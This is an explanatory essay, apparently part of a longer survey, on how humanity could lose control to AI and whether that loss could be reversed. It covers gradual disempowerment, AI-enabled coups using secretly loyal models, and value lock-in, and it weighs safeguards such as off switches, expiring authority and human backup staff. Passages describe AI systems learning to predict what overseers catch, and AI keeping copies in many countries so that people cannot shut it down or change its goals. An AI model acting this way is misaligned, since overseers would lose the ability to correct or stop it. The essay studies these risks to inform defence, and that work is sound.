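Such warnings may not be enough. Developers might train an AI to avoid only the bad behaviour they can detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting what their overseers would catch, so the number of incidents could fall without the systems becoming any safer. Even if everyone accepted the danger was real, some companies or states might go ahead for profit or military advantage. Carlsmith points to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and a consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions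 continued.

He gives examples on the other side too. After well-known accidents, countries such as the United States built far less nuclear power than they might have, and most scientists have avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. A frightening enough failure could lead governments to ban whole classes of AI system, but they would have to do so while people could still enforce the ban.

### Why companies have served people, and what AI could change

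On the second route, people lose control without any AI escaping or rebelling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot work without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever been able to do without people.

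Companies have had to pay people and make things people want. A cup of coffee, for example, reaches a customer because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and because the customer has earned enough to buy it. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of national output. If AI did most of the work, the money that now goes to workers would go elsewhere, and consumers would have less to spend.

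Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved into work that the machines could not do. An AI that matched people at nearly all intellectual tasks could do the new jobs too. It could also work all night, and a company could copy it in minutes. Firms that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than their rivals and might go out of business. People would have less reason to spend years learning a profession in which AI was about to be used, which would leave fewer experts and increase dependence on AI.

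AI companies already delegate some of their own research to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published its own measure of the share of its AI research that its Claude models "lead", which was 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure needs independent checking. Claude did this work under human supervision, and a research manager who disliked the results could still give the work back to people, though that would be harder after ten years in which nobody had trained to do it.

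Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand and stop them. They have no unit for measuring either, and they point out that a growing gap does not prove that control has become inadequate. Anthropic's figure is evidence that AI is doing much of the work, but it is little evidence of how well the supervisors are keeping up.

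Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic loss. In the milder one, people live well on dividends or state payments, but most of the economy serves purposes they neither choose nor understand. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Entertainment might be almost free while food is expensive.

A standard objection from economics, based on comparative advantage, gives good reason to expect some human work to survive even if AI were better at everything. Companies would profit most by using AI where its lead was largest and leaving other work to people. But this does not guarantee good wages. If a company can run an AI that does a day's bookkeeping for two dollars, it has no reason to pay a person much more than that for the same work. Wages would hold up better if computer chips stayed scarce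 or if customers insisted on human nurses and teachers.

People who own shares might also live on the profits of AI, but that might not preserve their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the argument that England's landed aristocrats held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shareholders also rely on courts and police to enforce their claims, so their position would depend on what happened to the state.

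### A state that lives on taxes from AI companies

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and even a tyrant depends on guards who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historians and political scientists who argue that this dependence helped to produce public schooling and wider political rights. South Korea and Taiwan had authoritarian governments that invested in education because their economies required it, and both became democracies within about two generations.

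One of these ties is weaker in rentier states, which live largely on income from sources such as oil. These states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing ordinary people much, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics.

A hypothetical democracy of 50 million people taxes all income at 30%. At first, workers receive 60% of national income. Twenty years later, AI has doubled national income, but workers receive only 10% of it and AI companies receive 70%. The amounts below are in billions of dollars a year.

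| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Tax from wages | 360 (60% of revenue) | 120 (10%) |
| Tax from AI companies | almost none | 840 (70%) |
| Tax from other profits | 240 (40%) | 240 (20%) |
| Total revenue | 600 | 1,200 |

The government spends the extra $600 billion on a grant of $12,000 for every citizen. Average take-home pay has fallen from $16,800 per person to $5,600, but the grant brings the average to $17,600, slightly more than before. Nobody has staged a coup, and the next election takes place on time.

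The government's incentives have changed, though. Suppose its universities cost 10 billion a year. They used to raise wages by 40 billion, which brought in 12 billion in tax, so they paid for themselves. Now that AI does most graduate work, they raise wages by only 5 billion, which brings in 1.5 billion. A finance minister who needs to save money will notice that the universities cost 8.5 billion a year more than they bring in.

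Citizens have also lost much of their power to put pressure on the state. A month-long strike by every worker would once have cost the government at least 5% of its yearly revenue, and far more as factories and shops closed. It would now cost less than 1%, in lost wage tax, and the AI companies would keep working. The government could also stop paying grants to people who joined a protest. But if one of the AI companies threatened to move its data centres abroad, the government would have to listen.

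Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. The grant protects people if they lose their wages, but it makes them depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer needs them.

Democracy would not necessarily end in this example. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one despite its large oil income. Strong courts and habits of voting can outlast the conditions that helped to create them, and the voters in the example could elect a party that put the grant into the constitution. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, police its streets and serve in its army. The argument about AI is that all these needs might weaken in the same few decades, which has not happened in any oil state.

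AI could take over much of the work of the police and the army. It could also draft laws and advise judges, and the resulting rules might be so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand them. Elections might continue while ministers relied on AI for their knowledge of each problem, the available options and what the law allowed.

### Ideas that no longer need people to spread them

Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on. A harmful ideology can spread widely, but if it ruins the communities that hold it, it tends to lose the people who spread it. This has roughly limited how destructive a culture could become. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the limit would weaken if AI systems wrote most of what people read and also exchanged ideas among themselves, because an ideology could then keep spreading however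 much it harmed people.

Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' systems could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and developers now train their products not to behave this way. But Sydney had spread partly because AI systems could reproduce it easily, which is a new reason for a piece of culture to survive.

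This part of the case is weaker than the economic part, because people can refuse to read things, and parents and teachers still pass on a great deal in person. It would be more convincing if most people came to rely on AI companions for friendship and advice. Such companions already attract users by offering patience and affection at any hour, and someone who gave them up might have few human friends to go back to.

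### A kind guardian that nobody can dismiss

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, describes a version of gradual disempowerment in which the AI acts in humanity's best interests. He compares it to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone who cannot manage their own affairs. As AI advice on careers, partners and votes became better than people's own judgement, people would have to obey it or do worse by deciding for themselves. Krook thinks most would obey, and that institutions would then begin to resist human decisions.

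He also expects that people who stop making decisions will lose the ability to make them well. If doctors stopped making diagnoses for thirty years, they could no longer tell when the AI was wrong, so a law requiring a doctor's signature would protect nobody.

Krook assumes that it is illogical to reject better advice, but people often care about making a choice themselves, not only about its result. A woman who marries a man against every adviser's warning is not necessarily confused. The guardianship comparison also leaves out a step, since a guardian gets power from a court. Good advice becomes control only when somebody gives it legal force or when people can no longer manage without it. The loss of skills makes the second believable.

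### Harms that build up to a collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also describes a slow disaster, but hers ends when an ordinary shock brings down a society weakened by many smaller harms. She calls this catastrophe "accumulative", in contrast to the usual "decisive" kind, such as a sudden takeover.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have taken over networks of household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

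Suppose an attack then cuts the power for a week. A healthy society would get through it, but in this one many families have no savings, and people ignore the emergency broadcasts because they have seen so many fake ones. They empty the shops, the police cannot cope, and the disorder stops repair crews from reaching the power stations, which prolongs the blackout. None of these problems would have been fatal alone, but each makes the next one worse.

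Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may go on working very efficiently after they stop needing people. In Kasirzadeh's account, institutions stop working, so her disaster is a route to civilisational collapse. She defines it as a collapse without recovery, but the reasons for expecting survivors to rebuild apply to it as well. If the data centres failed along with everything else, the survivors would not have to take back control from an AI.

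### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues against both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group that people would notice a slow loss of control and resist it. He says their accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. For example, job losses weaken the state, and a weak state allows more job losses. In his view, they leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, new laws, sabotage or revolution.

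People have often resisted new machines. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the AI industry, opposing radicals who have lost their work to AI.

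He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party could hold back AI if it saw a threat to its control. People everywhere would lose agency at once only if all these systems failed in the same way.

Predictions can change what happens. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction that humans will lose control to AI could instead alarm people into preventing it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development, perhaps before such AI exists.

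He is right that these accounts describe a rather passive public, but Kulveit and colleagues had already answered part of the objection. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. A country that restrained AI to protect its citizens might become poorer and weaker than one that did not, so the most powerful states could be those whose people had the least say. They admit that limits on AI would work poorly without international agreement, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

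Jedlička's historical cases also partly support the other side. He accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Workers did better later, when they could stop factories by striking, which worked because the owners needed them. The screenwriters had leverage for the same reason. Resistance to AI would be most effective early, while companies still depended on human labour and governments on human soldiers.

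People may have little reason to resist at that stage. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise for years as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If that is roughly right, people would be most content when they had the most power to change course. But nobody knows whether wages would follow this path, and early job losses in a few professions could provoke a political reaction well before wages collapsed.

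Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. If he is right, people are less likely to lose power gradually and peacefully, but violent conflict over AI is more likely. A government that won such a conflict with automated weapons would have little reason to fear another.

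Nobody has a reliable probability for this route. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. His estimate is several times Carlsmith's figure for takeover, but it is a personal judgement, and Kulveit and colleagues offer no estimate of their own.

### A few people with an obedient army

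*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) examines the third route, in which a small group uses AI to seize power and then rules without needing anyone else's cooperation.

Would-be dictators have always needed many helpers. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. A president who refused to leave office today would need officers to obey him, officials to carry out his decrees and workers to keep the country running. He would have to worry about how many of them would refuse.

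If AI systems flew the drones, monitored the phones and ran the ministries, a ruler would need far fewer people to carry out his orders. He might order the systems to obey him rather than the law. A company executive or a senior engineer might secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the armed forces might later adopt it. Or a company might keep its best system to itself and use it to outmanoeuvre a government that had nothing comparable.

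This route assumes less about the technology than Carlsmith's does, because the AI can stay under human control. It requires someone who wants to rule, as many people throughout history have. It also requires large numbers of reliable weapons and robots, and a rival faction or a foreign state with its own AI might fight back. Such a coup would be much harder if rules kept several groups of people in charge of military AI and let outsiders inspect it for hidden loyalties.

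The seizure of power could also lead to an AI takeover. A dictator who has replaced his generals and officials with AI must trust those systems completely, because he has nobody else to check them. If their goals turned out to differ from his, he would be as powerless as the people he had overthrown.

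## Whether lost control could be won back

Dictators have always lost power in the end, if only by dying. Anyone who thinks that people could never regain control from AI must explain why rule by AI would not also end. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the fullest explanation. Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as a ruler or a set of values, is very likely to last for an extremely long time.

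Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their claim assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and that the institution's founders know how to align AI with their goal. It also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

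They are most confident that the institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up economic growth and new technology if either threatened its stability. To last trillions of years, it would have to move into space before the ageing sun destroyed the Earth, and avoid defeat by aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long.

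These estimates are about what is possible, and the analysis includes little on how likely anyone is to build such an institution. It also doesn't cover the world after an AI takeover. An AI that had seized power would have its own alignment problem, since its copies and successors would have to share its goals, but it could try the same methods.

### Why past regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, thinks changes of leader were by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. AI systems need not age, and one with copies in many places could survive accidents and assassins. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicated that if nobody aged, the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years, so death may explain less than Caplan supposes.

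Other regimes fell to rebellion. Sometimes the soldiers or police joined in or stood aside, and sometimes the rebels won even though the regime's supporters stayed loyal. AI soldiers aligned with the regime would not change sides, and a regime with enough of them could defeat everyone else.

Foreign powers ended many other regimes. Foreign armies defeated Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec Empire after about a century. Foreigners can also change a country without invading. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after American warships arrived in 1853. A world government would face no such outside pressure, because there would be no foreign countries.

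New inventions have also changed what people believed. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop once people or machines had invented every major technology. They might stop sooner if one power were so far ahead that no invention could help its opponents catch up.

The history of failed regimes is therefore weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems. But Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that their list of causes of failure is complete, and a regime that lasted a million years would have time to encounter others that nobody has thought of.

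### Storing a goal without error

Written instructions leave gaps. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem created by a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could store a whole AI mind that understood its goal, and consult that mind about new cases. The mind would be stored as a very long string of ones and zeros, and hardware faults occasionally turn a one into a zero.

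The simplest protection is to keep three copies of each digit and go by the majority, a method that IBM's *repetition codes* explains. If the digit is 1, the copies read 111. If a fault changes one of them, they read 101, and the majority is still 1. The method fails only if at least two copies are wrong at once. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is wrong is then

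3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup>,

or about 0.03%. More copies reduce it further. The table assumes that each copy has a 1% chance of an error every year, and that the institution compares and repairs the copies once a year.

| Copies of the digit | Chance of losing it in one year | Chance of losing it within 1,000 years | Chance of losing it within a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
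| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost certain | almost certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 26% | almost certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | almost certain |
| 7 | 1 in 3 million | 0.03% | 29% |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million | 0.001% | 1.2% |

Each extra pair of copies lowers the yearly risk by a factor of about 30. A mind would have a vast number of digits to protect, but real hardware makes far fewer errors than in this example, and engineers have more efficient error-correcting codes.

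Distance can protect whole sites in the same way. Suppose an institution keeps its records at five sites, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed on any day, and rebuilds a lost site within a day. Over a billion years, the chance that it ever loses all five on the same day is about 0.04%.

Like Rodriguez's figures for scattered groups of survivors, these results hold only if failures are independent. If a single cause damaged every copy, the vote would fail. Error correction also does not protect against changes the system makes deliberately. If an AI revised its goal and saved the new version, error correction would preserve that version in every copy.

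### Systems that keep learning

Nobody has solved alignment, but Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution would need to solve only an easy version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so its founders would not have to align a superintelligence. Their AI could also be slow and expensive, because they could ban its competitors. Its values would not have to match theirs exactly. An AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge a few borderline cases as long as it stopped every flagrant violation.

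Keeping a system aligned while it learns is harder. People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits and beliefs, so new experiences can change those values, and the same may be true of AI. The words in a goal can also become unclear. Suppose an AI's task is to ensure that citizens elect their government, and people then learn to copy their minds into computers. Letting every copy vote would allow a rich candidate to win by making a million copies of himself, but barring all copies might exclude most of the thinking beings in the country. Two equally loyal AI systems might disagree about which rule the founders would have wanted.

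For a hard case like this, the institution could start a fresh copy of its original AI and ask for a ruling. It could also brief several copies in different ways, let them argue, and go by the majority. It could reset its ordinary AI workers often and have less experienced copies supervise the ones that needed to learn a lot. MacAskill makes a related case for lock-in in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), and compares consulting the original AI to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what the US Constitution meant.

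A vote protects much less against a bad argument than against a hardware fault, though, because identical copies have the same weaknesses. If an argument has a 1% chance of misleading one copy because of a flaw in its design, it has about a 1% chance of misleading all three. If the copies erred independently, the chance of misleading a majority would be about 0.03%. Different briefings would help only if they exposed the flaw.

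The institution could forbid its systems to think about philosophy, or stop all technological progress so that new cases rarely arose. Both would be drastic, and an institution that stopped progress too early might be unable to leave the Earth in time. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within if it wanted to. They admit they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift, and this claim is the least certain part of their case.

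### Guarding against disasters and rivals

Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in any century. At that rate, an institution as vulnerable as humanity would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. The claim that an institution could last millions of years therefore requires AI to be much tougher than people. It might well be, because an asteroid or a supervolcano threatens people everywhere mainly by filling the sky with dust that blocks the sunlight crops need. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared, and germs would not affect them.

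The institution would also have to defeat human opponents and disloyal AI. Finnveden and colleagues consider an arrangement in which every person has an AI watcher. In 2022, eight chips that together could probably match the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people day and night would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output that year. If the price fell sixfold every decade, the slow end of the historical range they give, the watching would cost about $3 trillion a year after thirty years.

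They don't think a ruler would need to watch people this closely. It would mainly have to stop anyone from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or escaping into space to build one there. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, since a hack could do more widespread damage if power were so concentrated.

### How temporary power could become permanent

MacAskill describes several other ways for values to outlast the people who first held them. Rulers might live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies. In his example, Stalin copies himself and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A government might design its citizens to approve of it, and would then not need to spy on them. People might also learn to edit their own minds, and a zealot could then make himself permanently certain of his religion.

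Some of these changes could happen without a dictator. Parents and companies in a free country might design the next generation, human or AI, to hold the moral views of the time, and so stop the young from correcting the old. Rival countries could also have AI systems enforce a treaty between them forever.

Settling space might also make the balance of power permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the groups that reach them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill thinks the sun probably gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way. Settlement could therefore begin soon after AI had transformed industry, in which case whoever held power then would take nearly every star system.

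A ruler would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the point at which each period in power is long enough to secure a longer one. A world government might be secure for 10 years, use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40.

Such a government could last a surprisingly long time. If it has a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of surviving twenty, or about 10 million years. If it can also halve the risk from each stage to the next, its chance of lasting for ever is about 81%. If it instead faced a 10% risk every decade, its chance of surviving for 1,000 years would be less than 1 in 30,000.

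Humans' chance of regaining control depends on whether a ruler can keep using power to become more secure at this rate. Human rulers have not managed it, partly because they die and partly because each new generation of officials has its own ambitions. AI could remove both obstacles, but nobody has shown that the risk of losing power would fall steadily instead of levelling out. MacAskill himself isn't confident that such events will occur. He expects this century to reduce the variance in how valuable the future will be by about a third, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

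### Whether competition would continue

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objected to an earlier version of this case by MacAskill. Hanson points out that immortality does not produce stable values, since cities, firms and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age as people do, but it "consistently rots". He adds that immortality does not end competition either, since bacteria compete, and until recently biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal.

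Lock-in would therefore happen only if a power that already had stable values took over the world. Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios might achieve this. In it, a single AI very quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, which Hanson doubts will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilisation would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

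His examples are weaker than they seem. Firms and nations change partly because their members leave, die and disagree, whereas an AI institution could replace its staff with tested copies. Software often stops working because people change the machines and programs around it, but an institution that controlled all of those could leave them unchanged. His doubt about a sudden takeover is a stronger point, though great powers might also create a dominant institution by agreement. As for the aliens, a billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed, which would be effectively permanent for anyone living under AI rule.

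Holden Karnofsky had argued that this century may be the most important in history, partly because AI could fix the shape of society for billions of years. In Karnofsky (2021), *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he too called lock-in a weak point in the argument and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could greatly reduce the instability that comes from ageing, new generations, disorder and natural shocks, but he is less sure about competition between societies, in which a government with complete control at home can still lose a war.

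Karnofsky suggests that competition might end in one of three ways. The first developer of advanced AI might gain a lead equal to several centuries of progress. The great powers might divide up the galaxy and agree not to attack one another. Or settlements in space might be easy to defend.

He also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because an open society can close itself in any year but a closed one may never reopen. If the chance of closing is 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance is 63% within 1,000 years and 99% within 5,000. This assumes that an open society can't reduce the yearly chance to near zero. If it could, its openness would be very stable, which is itself a kind of lock-in and perhaps a good one.

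Competition would not necessarily leave people free to choose their future anyway. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. On this view, competitive pressure made farming replace foraging without anyone deciding that it should. Assadi thinks that a world government, strong agreements among states or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent this kind of future. Karnofsky thinks similar conditions would allow lock-in, so ending competition could make both a well-chosen future and a permanent tyranny possible.

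If AI systems kept competing with one another, Karnofsky thinks the most aggressive and hardest-working ones might fill the galaxy. If competition ended, the ruling institution might become less competent, even if its goals stayed the same. A reader of the essay *decoupling deliberation from competition* worries that societies without pressure from rivals quickly backslide, or drift at random in how they reason. If so, a dominant institution would be more fragile than its designers hoped.

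Distance is another source of change, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and a government on Earth could not settle a dispute on the far side. Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution that only wanted to survive could stay within a few neighbouring star systems. Colonies further away could carry exact copies of its goals and a procedure for settling differences if they ever met. Even if a colony's goals did change, it might be unable to conquer the others. One reader of a talk by Carlsmith on competition after AGI guessed that there is about an 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space. People left on Earth would gain from a quarrel among the colonies only if one side came back to help them.

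### AI still needs people to run it

Finnveden and colleagues assume that AI can do everything an institution needs, including producing its energy and materials. But today people make the chips, mine the copper and repair the power stations. As long as that remains true, no AI could hold power for long if these workers united against it.

Such unity would be hard to achieve, because a ruler needs only enough workers to keep things running. People have mined coal and driven trains for governments they hated because they had families to feed. An AI that controlled wages and food deliveries could put workers under the same pressure, and if those in one country refused, it might buy what it needed from another. Shutting down its data centres might also stop the payments and hospital systems that the strikers relied on.

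Better robots would gradually remove even this hold. Nobody knows how long that will take, and physical work such as repairing a furnace or laying a cable may be harder to automate than intellectual work. If automating it took another thirty years, people would have that long to undo a mistake, but if AI designed good robots within two or three years, the time might run out before people agreed that they had made one.

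### Lasting values, lasting rulers and lasting exclusion

Discussions of permanence often conflate three claims: that particular values will last, that AI will keep ruling, and that people will stay excluded from power. One can be true while another is false, as in these possible futures.

| Possible future | Do the original values last? | Does AI keep ruling? | Do people stay excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
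| An AI enforces a fixed constitution that nobody can amend | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems fight one another, and each winner has new goals | No | Yes | Yes |
| A dictator lives for ever and rules through obedient AI | Perhaps | No | Nearly everyone does |
| An AI protects elections and obeys the winners | Only the commitment to elections | No | No |
| AI rule breaks down after the last people have died | No | No | Yes |

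Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, would call the dictator's rule "AI-enabled" because a person leads it. The group uses "AI-led" only for lock-in by AI systems themselves. Finnveden and colleagues observe that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting. An AI that protects elections might therefore be stable for millions of years without disempowering anyone.

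AI systems could change their goals many times without returning any power to people. Human values have changed enormously since the Roman Empire, and empires all over the world have replaced one another, but chimpanzees have gained no control as a result. Most objections to lock-in therefore don't show that people could regain control. They are reasons to doubt that values last, since drift, competition and distance could change what an AI civilisation wants over a million years.

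People would be better placed to regain control than chimpanzees are, because they could understand a conflict among their AI rulers, plan for it and make offers to one side. If the rulers changed every 1,000 years and each change had a 1% chance of restoring human control, the average wait would be 100,000 years. But if people had nothing to offer and no means of acting, the chance at each change might be close to zero, and frequent changes would hardly help. An AI might also come to value human freedom and hand power back, but nobody has given a good reason to expect its values to change in that way.

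Gradual disempowerment could exclude people from control even if no AI were trying to preserve anything. Exclusion would not require perfect storage or a single ruler with a plan. The case that people would stay excluded is therefore stronger than the case that any particular values would last, at least once AI could maintain itself. Before then, whether people could regain control depends on how much they still have of what they would need to do so.

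### What people would need to regain control

People can't remove an AI that runs the electricity grid unless some of them can run the grid themselves. Suppose a country stops training grid engineers in 2040. If engineers work from age 25 to 65 and their ages are evenly spread, half will have retired by 2060 and the last will retire in 2080. Manuals would survive, but much of the engineers' practical skill would not be in them. A government could keep a permanent staff of engineers and have them run the grid without AI for a few weeks each year. This would cost money every year and seem wasteful while nothing went wrong, so finance ministers would be tempted to cut it.

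People also need bargaining power, which means being able to withhold something that whoever is in charge needs. Labour, taxes and military service have provided it, but all three will count for less if AI does the work. A law could reserve a few essential jobs for people, such as running the power stations that supply data centres. This would be much cheaper than a general ban on automation, but a few thousand workers would be easier to bribe or threaten than a whole labour force, and they might use their position for their own benefit. The law would also achieve little if companies could move their data centres to a country without such a law, so governments would have to agree on it.

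To regain control, institutions would have to turn public opposition into a decision that the AI obeyed. A parliament could grant an AI authority that expired every two years unless members voted to renew it. The AI would then find it harder to gain power that people could not take back, because it could not use one term to award itself a longer one. Members might renew its authority automatically, though, if they relied on the same AI to assess its performance.

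Formation Research proposes a technical version of the same idea. Designers could build AI systems to stop working after a set time, or to restart regularly and lose what they had learned, which would give others a chance to take over. The group admits that this fails if an AI can alter its own design. It would also help little if the only replacement was another copy of the same system, so people would need either a different AI or trained staff ready to step in.

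The methods of lock-in could also protect people's right to change course. An AI could guard a constitution that only a vote of the citizens could change, and Finnveden and colleagues think this kind of stability could plausibly be good. But if a design mistake led the AI to ignore the vote, the citizens would have no stronger force to turn to. It would be safer to try this first on something small, such as a city's transport, while people could still overrule the AI.

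No institution would help people win back control if they had stopped wanting it. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*, a 2026 collection of expert opinion, predicts that future generations "may accept displacement by AI as their lot in life". People born decades after the change would never have seen their elders govern. They would be more likely to want control if they had practised using it on juries and local councils whose decisions still had consequences.

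Finally, people would need the physical means to switch the machines off and to live without them. The staff of a data centre can cut its power today, but they could lose that ability if robots guarded the building. Cutting the power might also achieve nothing if the AI had copies in twenty countries. Those copies would protect the AI's goal from people who wanted to change it, as well as from earthquakes. Governments could limit the number of copies, require off switches that no software can override, and keep some military units that do not depend on AI.

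They would also need stores of food and medicine, and water pumps that people could work by hand. A planned shutdown of one service for a few days would test these preparations. If any failed, engineers could switch the service back on and fix them, which they might not be able to do in a real conflict with the AI.

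## What would be lost if AI governed the future

Suppose people never regain control, and AI governs for the millions or even trillions of years that Forethought considers possible in its study of lock-in. How bad that would be depends partly on why human agency is worth having. People might value having a say in their common future for its own sake, much as adults want to run their own lives even when a parent could run them better. They might also value it as a way to correct moral mistakes, as when campaigners persuaded parliaments to abolish slavery.

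### A good life with no say

An AI might rule the world kindly. Under such an AI, nobody would go hungry, doctors could treat nearly every disease, and people would choose their own jobs, partners and religions. They would still argue about politics, but their arguments would change nothing. The AI would permanently decide what the laws are, how many people there will be and what happens to the other planets.

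If this AI never makes a moral mistake, its subjects have lost only self-government, because there is nothing for them to correct. Krook thinks no reward could make up for a loss of autonomy, and uses the example of the "happy slave" described by American pro-slavery writers. George Fitzhugh claimed in 1857 that the enslaved people of the South were the happiest in the world, and visitors from the North remarked on their singing in the fields. But Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that nobody deprived of freedom can be truly happy.

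Douglass showed that the slaveholders were wrong about how enslaved people felt, but that doesn't settle the case of a kind AI whose subjects really do live well. Krook is also writing about each person's ability to direct their own life, which this AI mostly leaves alone. His better argument comes from a definition of freedom he quotes, under which a free person is "not subject to the arbitrary power of another". By that standard the AI's subjects are unfree even if it never interferes with them, because they could do nothing if it did.

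It is hard to say how much this kind of freedom is worth. Many people have risked their lives for national independence, which suggests they valued it highly, but colonial rulers were seldom kind, so these people also had other reasons to fight. A mother whose child would have died of malaria under human government might reasonably prefer to be governed by AI.

Suppose the AI is right about almost everything but wrongly believes that the billions of digital minds it uses as workers feel nothing. People might discover the truth and publish it, but the AI could ignore them for a million years. In this case, people have also lost the ability to correct a mistake, and this loss could be serious even if the AI is wiser than they are.

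Suppose the AI's mistake removes 30% of the value that each century could have had. People governing themselves would start with a worse mistake, one that removes 60%, but would have a 10% chance of correcting it each century. Correcting it would take ten centuries on average, so they would lose the equivalent of six centuries of value. If the AI's smaller mistake were never corrected, the loss over 1,000 centuries would be equivalent to 300 centuries of value.

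That calculation assumes that people never relapse. If they had a 10% chance each century of making an equally bad new mistake, they would eventually be in error half the time and lose 30% on average, the same as under the AI. In this example, self-government does better only if people are more likely in any century to correct a mistake than to make a new one. The abolition of legal slavery and the spread of votes for women are grounds for hope, but two centuries of progress in some countries is a short record for predicting the next million years.

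### What people would have made of the future

Bostrom and Ord think permanent rule by an AI with bad goals would destroy most of the future's value, because they measure the loss against humanity's potential. A civilisation that kept control of its future could take thousands of years to work out what was worth doing, then do it across many star systems. People under a permanent ruler could reach the same conclusions but never act on them. This measure compares the AI's future with what people could achieve, which may be far more than they actually would.

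In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks the world probably has a better than 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. If the world avoids that loss, he expects the future to be less than 10% as good as the "best feasible" one, which he defines as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

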